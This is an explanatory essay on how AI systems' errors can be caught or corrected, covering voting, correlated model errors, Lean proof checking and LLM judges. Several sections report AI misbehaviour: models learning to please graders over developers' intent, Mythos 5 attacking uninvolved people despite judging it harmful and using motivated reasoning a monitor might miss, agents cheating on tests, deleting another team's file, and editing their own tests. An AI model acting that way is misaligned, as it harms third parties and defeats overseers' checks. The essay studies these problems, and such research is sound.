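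The flaw may also be in the part of the system that is supposed to correct errors. A system that is wrong about how much detail people want can find out by asking. But a system that has learned to seek its overseer's approval will treat complaints as information about how to win approval, and each correction may make it better at that. The overseer can also be mistaken, and a perfectly corrigible system will then help carry out the mistake.

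### Training that favours the grader

During training, a model that tries to please the grader usually looks the same as one that tries to do what its developers intended. The two can be told apart only when the grader and the developers disagree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created such disagreements. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Their measure is

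$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The gap is how often the model uses feature f when it believes the grader G wants it and the other party D doesn't, minus how often it uses f when those beliefs are swapped. If the rates are 80% and 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. Using two copies of the model matters because a single copy might use a feature, such as list comprehensions, more often just from having read about it.

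The gap grew during the run. When the researchers set users against developers, with no grader involved, the model's preferences stayed fairly flat, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. That belief had little effect on the early version's honesty.

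There is good evidence that the method measures what it should. The gap averaged 86 points for a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the o3 versions came from a single run without safety training, so the results don't show how released models behave.

Højmark and colleagues warn that more training may not remove the tendency. Punishing bad behaviour could teach a model to stop misbehaving, or it could only teach the model what this grader punishes, and the model would behave the same way in either case while the grader is watching. The second outcome is the worst case for Christiano's argument, because the overseer's corrections would teach the model more about the grader without changing the model's aim.

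### Knowing that an action is harmful

A model may also correctly judge an action to be wrong and take it anyway. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who were not involved in the test. The institute found that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual safeguards off.

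The model had described its targets as simulated, which suggested that better information might have stopped it. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

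After about four edits, the model usually said that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on the question, since the mismatch was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the target was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it may have recognised the test.

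The same doubt applies to a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs and Anthropic's later models in 1% or fewer. The later models suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

Mythos 5 seems to have had the knowledge it needed to stop. One possible explanation is that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues also see signs of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real. Every kind that appeared in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The evidence for both explanations is indirect because the researchers had no access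 to the details of the training.

A developer might respond by asking the model a direct question before every serious action. In these tests, that would have caught many of the attacks, but the answers became less reliable as the task went on, with Mythos 5 more often answering that the target was simulated. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. In a related incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

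## Combining several unreliable answers

A system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts tend to fail at different times. Suppose five people read the same gauge to see whether a valve is open, and each misreads it 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 0.12% of the time. In general, if n voters (an odd number) each err with probability q on a yes-or-no question,

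$$P(\text{majority wrong})=\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

Voting works without an error detector or any change to the voters, but only if each voter is right more often than wrong. If five voters are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

### When the vote counter can fail too

In a machine built entirely from unreliable parts, the part that counts the votes is unreliable as well. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). His parts were logic gates, which take in a few bits (each 0 or 1) and put out one bit. A noisy gate flips its output with probability ε. If such a gate takes the majority of three bits that are each independently wrong with probability a, its output is wrong with probability

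$$m(a)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3a^2-2a^3)$$

If each gate fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%), voting on bits that are each wrong 5% of the time produces a bit that is wrong 1.7% of the time. A second layer of voting lowers the error rate to about 1.1%, and more layers leave it just above 1%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate itself fails that often. But a machine that votes after every stage of a long computation can keep the error rate near 1% throughout, instead of letting errors build up.

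This method fails when there is too much noise. If the bits are only slightly better than coin tosses, with a just under 50%, a vote of three multiplies their advantage over a coin toss by at most 1.5. The noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The two effects cancel when ε is one-sixth, or about 16.7%. With ε = 20%, the advantage shrinks by at least 10% in every layer until the output is no better than a coin toss.

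Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that one-sixth is the exact noise limit for three-input gates of any kind, provided that each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Von Neumann's own proof had covered noise only up to 0.73%. The limit depends on the type of gate, and for two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a threshold of 8.9% in a paper with the same title as Hajek and Weller's.

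These numbers don't apply to language models, but they give a precise meaning to the condition in Geoffrey Irving's blog post that components must fail "rarely enough". The proofs that computation is possible below the thresholds also assume that gates fail independently, and independence is much harder to arrange for copies of a neural network.

### Programs that correct themselves

Voting among repeated runs of one program is useless if the program makes the same mistake every time. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to avoid this problem for certain mathematical functions in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, first presented in 1990. Their method runs the program on other, randomly chosen inputs and works out the answer from the results.

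It applies, for example, to linear functions, for which f(x + y) always equals f(x) + f(y). Take the function that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the last three digits, so that inputs and outputs run from 0 to 999 and then start again at 0. Suppose a program P is meant to compute this function but is wrong on 10 of the 1,000 inputs, including 250. Instead of running P on x = 250, the method picks a random number r and computes

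$$P(x+r)-P(r)$$

If r is 600, then x + r is 850. P returns 950 for 850 and 200 for 600. The difference is 750, which is correct, since 7 × 250 = 1,750.

Because r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so is x + r. Each of the two runs has a 1% chance of getting a bad input, so a trial fails at most 2% of the time. The majority answer from eleven trials, each with a new r, is wrong at most about 3 times in 100 million.

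This guarantee holds for every input, including the ten that P gets wrong, because it depends on the random choice of r and not on x. An attacker who knows those ten gains nothing by submitting them. The trials are also independent by construction.

The method fails if P is wrong too often, so Blum and his colleagues paired it with a test of the program. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that any program that passes the test is good enough to correct. One part of the test checks whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y) for many random pairs x and y. A program that always returned zero would pass this check, so the tester also needs some information about the function itself.

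This works only if there is an exact rule for turning the answers to random questions into the answer to the original question, and the rule is easier to carry out than the task itself. Most tasks have no such rule. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, and a doctor can't add a random case to a patient's symptoms and then subtract it from the diagnosis. Randomly rewording a question doesn't provide the same guarantee, because a model's errors on the different wordings may not be rare or independent.

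### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with a language model. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg available. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but almost never for many more.

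The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the new position. A program sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. No prompt included a record of earlier mistakes. Such a record can make models err more.

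If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, then

$$P(\text{step right})=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k},\qquad P(\text{all } s \text{ steps right})=\left(1+\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies these formulas to a model that is right 99% of the time on each of the 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right |
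|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer and adds only about one call per step. With a lead of five, the same model would complete a billion steps about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 when its answers were short, so Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run finished without a wrong move.

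They also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and their errors tended to fall on the same steps. One step, number 10,241, took 18 votes to settle. The paper prints two wrong answers to this step. In both, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

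The right move won that vote, but a million-step task will probably fail if a wrong answer is more common than the right one at even a single step. If the model had been right only 40% of the time at step 10,241, voting until one answer led by three would have picked the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would have picked it less than 2% of the time.

### Tasks that do not split into known steps

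The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every step has exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count matching votes. The next step depends only on the position of the disks and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They gave the model the strategy because they wanted to test whether it could carry out instructions rather than plan.

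A programmer looking for a bug doesn't know the steps in advance, and two good fixes are rarely identical character for character. If the first vote selects a bad plan, carrying it out without errors won't help.

Using each call for more moves doesn't work either. A model with 99% accuracy per move that had to make 1,000 moves per call would get only about 1 call in 23,000 entirely right, so collecting even a few matching votes would take tens of thousands of calls.

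In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model do the splitting as well. It broke the multiplication of large numbers into smaller problems, choosing by vote how to split each problem and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system got all the five-digit multiplications right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, although there are well-known ways to split arithmetic problems. The researchers leave open which important problems can't be split this way.

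### Separate programmers with the same mistakes

Engineers tried using voting to reduce software errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and takes the majority result. One team's mistake does no harm unless other teams' programs fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. In a million further tests, six programs never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the time.

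If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed together. Four of the students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

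Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its supporters still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused these critics of inaccuracy.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. More than one program failed on 429 of the million later tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

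Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can usually outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting would have helped much less without that outlier.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the proportion of the expected gain fell below 30%.

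### The floor under a vote

Even a small share of common failures limits what voting can achieve. Suppose every voter is wrong on the same 1% of inputs. On the rest they err independently, just often enough to bring each voter's total error rate to 5%. If c is the share of common failures and M is the majority's error rate on the other inputs, then

$$P(\text{majority wrong})=c+(1-c)\,M$$

| Voters | All errors independent | 1% of inputs defeat every voter |
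|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.0002% |
| No limit | 0% | 1% |

Five voters remove nearly all the error that voting can remove, and adding thousands more would leave the error rate at 1%.

Common failures also make agreement less informative. When five independent voters with a 5% error rate all give the same answer, that answer is wrong about once in 2.5 million times. If the voters all fail together on 1% of questions, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 80 times.

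Researchers often summarise correlation between voters as an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the average correlation between two voters' errors (ρ) is 0.3, a value *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses as an illustration, eight attempts at a maths problem count as 2.6 independent attempts. If ρ is 0.1, even a thousand voters count as only about ten independent voters, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

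This number measures how much the share of votes varies, which differs slightly from how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* proves that the majority still converges on the right answer as the group grows, if the shared causes of error never make a typical voter wrong more than half the time. The error that remains however many voters are added comes from the inputs on which most voters are wrong, so you can't work it out from the correlation alone.

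### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another collection of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. This suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors overlap more.

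Some of that overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because the questions came from MMLU and some of its official answers are wrong. If two models both give the true answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, they count as sharing an error, and accurate models will do this most often.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a harder version of the exam. That is a common failure rate of about 1.3%, close to the rate in the example above, although some of these questions may also have had wrong answer keys.

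A vote can even be less accurate than one of the models voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models missed a question, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer code and answers to questions. They treat each model's judgement of a case as the sum of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the common part. If each model is right with probability p, then the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

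$$\varepsilon_\infty=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

with Φ defined as in the calculations for noisy images. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that level, voters who are each wrong 5% of the time can't get their joint error rate below 1.7%, about 15 times the rate for just five independent voters. The formula treats all voters as equally accurate and equally correlated, so it gives only a rough idea of the floor for a real group.

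When Li and Hai sampled one model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote of three was hardly better than a single answer. Voting helped in the million-step experiment, which also sampled a single model, probably because the errors were of a different kind. GPT-4.1-mini could make each move correctly but occasionally slipped, and when Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. A model that has learned a common misconception will usually repeat it, and resampling can't correct that.

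### Making errors less alike

Using different models helps more than varying how one model works. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of models affected the benefit of voting much more than the programming language or prompt style did. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an unsuccessful attempt to make one model's errors on competition maths less alike by giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

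People can also change how many votes a decision requires. A company that checks code before release may require all its reviewing models to approve, because releasing a fault is worse than rejecting good code. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the threshold by the relative harm of the two mistakes reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlations brought the reduction to 16%.

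But no threshold can select a right answer that only one or two voters give. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right, 14 percentage points more than the majority got right. Selecting those answers would require a check that doesn't depend on how many models agree.

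## Checking answers with tools outside the network

A verifier checks each answer separately, so it can find a correct answer even if only one model in fifteen gives it. In the simplest arrangement, generate-and-verify, a model proposes an answer, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after each rejection. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the system never returns one, no matter how often the model is wrong.

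The model's error rate still determines how long the user waits. Let p be the chance that a try is right, and suppose that the tries are independent and the verifier accepts every right answer. The expected number of tries, N, satisfies

$$N=1+(1-p)N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac1p$$

because the first try always takes place and, with probability 1 − p, it fails and the process starts again. A model that is right 1% of the time needs 100 tries on average, and about 460 for a 99% chance of success.

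If p, the chance that a try is correct, is tiny, the system may never answer. For example, a proof might consist of 20 lemmas (intermediate results), each of which the model gets right one time in ten. If the model has to write the whole proof at once, it would succeed about once in 10²⁰ tries, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion tries per second. If the verifier can check each lemma separately, the model needs only about 10 tries per lemma, or 200 in total.

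### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and s the share of right ones. On any try, the system accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f and a right one with probability ps, so

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong}=\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+ps}$$

With p = 0.01, f = 0.01 and s = 1, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.0099/0.0199, or about 50%. The verifier rejects 99% of wrong answers, but the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, so the verifier accepts about one wrong answer for every right one.

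| Chance that a try is right (p) | Wrong share if f is 1 in 100 | Wrong share if f is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9.1% |

Harder tasks need better verifiers. Allowing more tries doesn't help, because each accepted answer has the same chance of being wrong. A second verifier that also accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers would lower f to 1 in 10,000 if the two failed independently, but would add nothing if both accepted the same wrong answers.

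The value of f also depends on the model, since some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Training that rewards a model for passing a check can raise f by teaching the model which wrong answers pass.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result of this method so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, instead of a conventional paper.

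A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows those rules. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the definition of addition turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1, and the definitions of 3 and 4 turn that into 4. Proofs can also use results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the kernel has already checked.

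Until recently, people had to write out most of these steps themselves. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Mathematicians could establish that the Riemann proof was correct without understanding it or knowing how many failed attempts preceded it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes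 separate checks he ran. He found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contained no hidden assumptions. An independently written kernel also checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

On November 25, a team at Anthropic released a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with AI help still lacks written proofs for thirteen of the steps, although the Lean code proves them all.

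### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. According to skybrian's excerpt from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel.

Running a second checker usually catches such a proof, but both checkers can miss it. The independent checker nanoda did not have the July bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. In August, Lean's developers fixed another bug that had let a false proof through both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also describe faults underneath the kernel, including errors in older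 versions of the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers.

AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen a model try this unless asked to. Breitner responded to the bugs by creating con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche and a second checker of this kind, con-ron, both accepted the Riemann proof. Their guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians also assume.

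People also have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

$$a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The kernel would reject any proof of it, and someone would soon notice the mistake. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept its proof.

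In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with usable Lean code by the blog's count. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the paper's main theorem.

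For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is very small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis that mathematicians had added to Mathlib well before the proof existed. Experts had examined that statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The classification of finite simple groups, another theorem with an AI-written formal proof, is harder to trust because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

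A hardware fault could also make a computer accept an invalid proof. This risk is negligible for the Riemann proof, because unrelated faults would have had to produce the same wrong result on many machines.

### Tests that a program can pass without working

A software test suite is a partial verifier because it checks only some inputs. If the tests for a leap-year program cover only 1999, 2000 and 2004, a program that stores those three answers passes even though it has no rule for leap years.

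*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 programming tasks, passes the tests on another 20 by cheating, and fails the rest. The tests accept 80 programs, a quarter of which don't do what the user wanted.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

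| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences between models suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them. These tests don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where they may have fewer chances to do so. A model might also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

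Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have counted the deletion as a success.

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

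Some generate-and-verify systems keep a shared record of failed attempts. Agents can use the record to avoid repeating mistakes, but they can also learn from it how to cheat. Hiding rejected cheats from other agents should help, and so should using tests that the agents can't see, but neither makes the tests complete.

### Documents that the model misreads

A search engine can supply facts missing from the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. This works well for short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of one standard set correctly, close to the highest score possible given errors in the answer key. The model still has to find the right document and read it correctly, and both steps are harder when the answer depends on details.

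*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. Models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge looked up and read the sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, if its details were wrong or if it didn't support the claim. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented software packages and functions, and a single one made the whole response count as a hallucination.

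The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
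| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average error rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. The questions covered specialised material and required long, detailed answers, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

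Search was much better at preventing invented sources than misreported ones. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions that had a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They could confirm that such a paper existed but couldn't read the details.

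### Models as judges

Fan and colleagues' judge was a language model, a version of GPT-5-mini that could search the web. Using a model to judge is often the only practical option. Two people needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims by hand, because they first had to understand the papers.

The judge agreed with the two people's joint verdict on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was correct, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so some of these cases were probably unclear.

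A judge's mistakes also distort measured error rates, just as wrong labels do. The judge found that when Opus used search, its sources didn't support 29.5% of its claims about research. If the judge was wrong at random on 12.1% of claims, the true rate was about 23%. But the judge's errors may not have been random, and the estimate comes from a small sample in one subject.

GPT-5-mini was also tested on the benchmark without search, and 75.9% of its output counted as hallucinated. It could still be a useful judge because comparing a claim with a document is easier than recalling the facts from memory. A judge that has no documents loses this advantage because it must rely on memory too.

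Such a judge is also likely to share errors with the model it judges, since different language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts all its right answers. If the judge also accepts 10% of the wrong answers, about 1.1% of accepted answers are wrong. If it instead accepts the 60% of wrong answers that come from a misconception it shares with the model, the figure is 6.3%.

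### Which tasks have a usable specification

Generate-and-verify works best when people can state exactly what a right answer is and a program can check it with little computation. Formal mathematics, logic puzzles and some programming tasks meet both conditions. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original in the right order, and a program can check this for any list, however it was sorted.

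Many tasks have a specification for only part of the work. A program can check whether a legal brief cites real cases and whether its quotations match the originals, but not whether its argument is persuasive. Developers can reduce errors in the parts they can check, but a model that learns to pass those checks may get no better at the rest.

For other tasks, the only reliable check is to try the answer in the world. A chemist can test whether a new material conducts electricity, but if each test takes a week and 1% of proposals work, the first success takes about two years on average. If a wrong treatment could be fatal, a doctor can't try one after another on a patient until something works. For advice about a job, there may be no agreed standard for judging whether it was right, even years later.

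### Whether an outside check counts as self-correction

A model that revises a proof after Lean rejects it isn't correcting itself in the intrinsic sense, because it learned from Lean that the proof was wrong. But if "the system" means the model together with Lean, the system has found and fixed its own error without human help. People who disagree about whether AI can correct itself may simply be defining the system differently.

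Outside tools also differ in what they contribute. Lean mainly makes the checking dependable. It adds no facts about the world, and a model could apply the same logical rules in its own written reasoning if it had enough time and made no mistakes. A search engine or a laboratory test adds information that the model may have no other way to get.

The diagonal argument still applies to a model combined with Lean. But with a sound checker, the system gives no answer to the questions it can't get right, instead of a false one.

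This protection fails if the model can alter its checker. An agent with permission to edit its own tests can delete the ones that fail. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring as cheating. When the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof, they guarded against a related risk by running the checkers on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.
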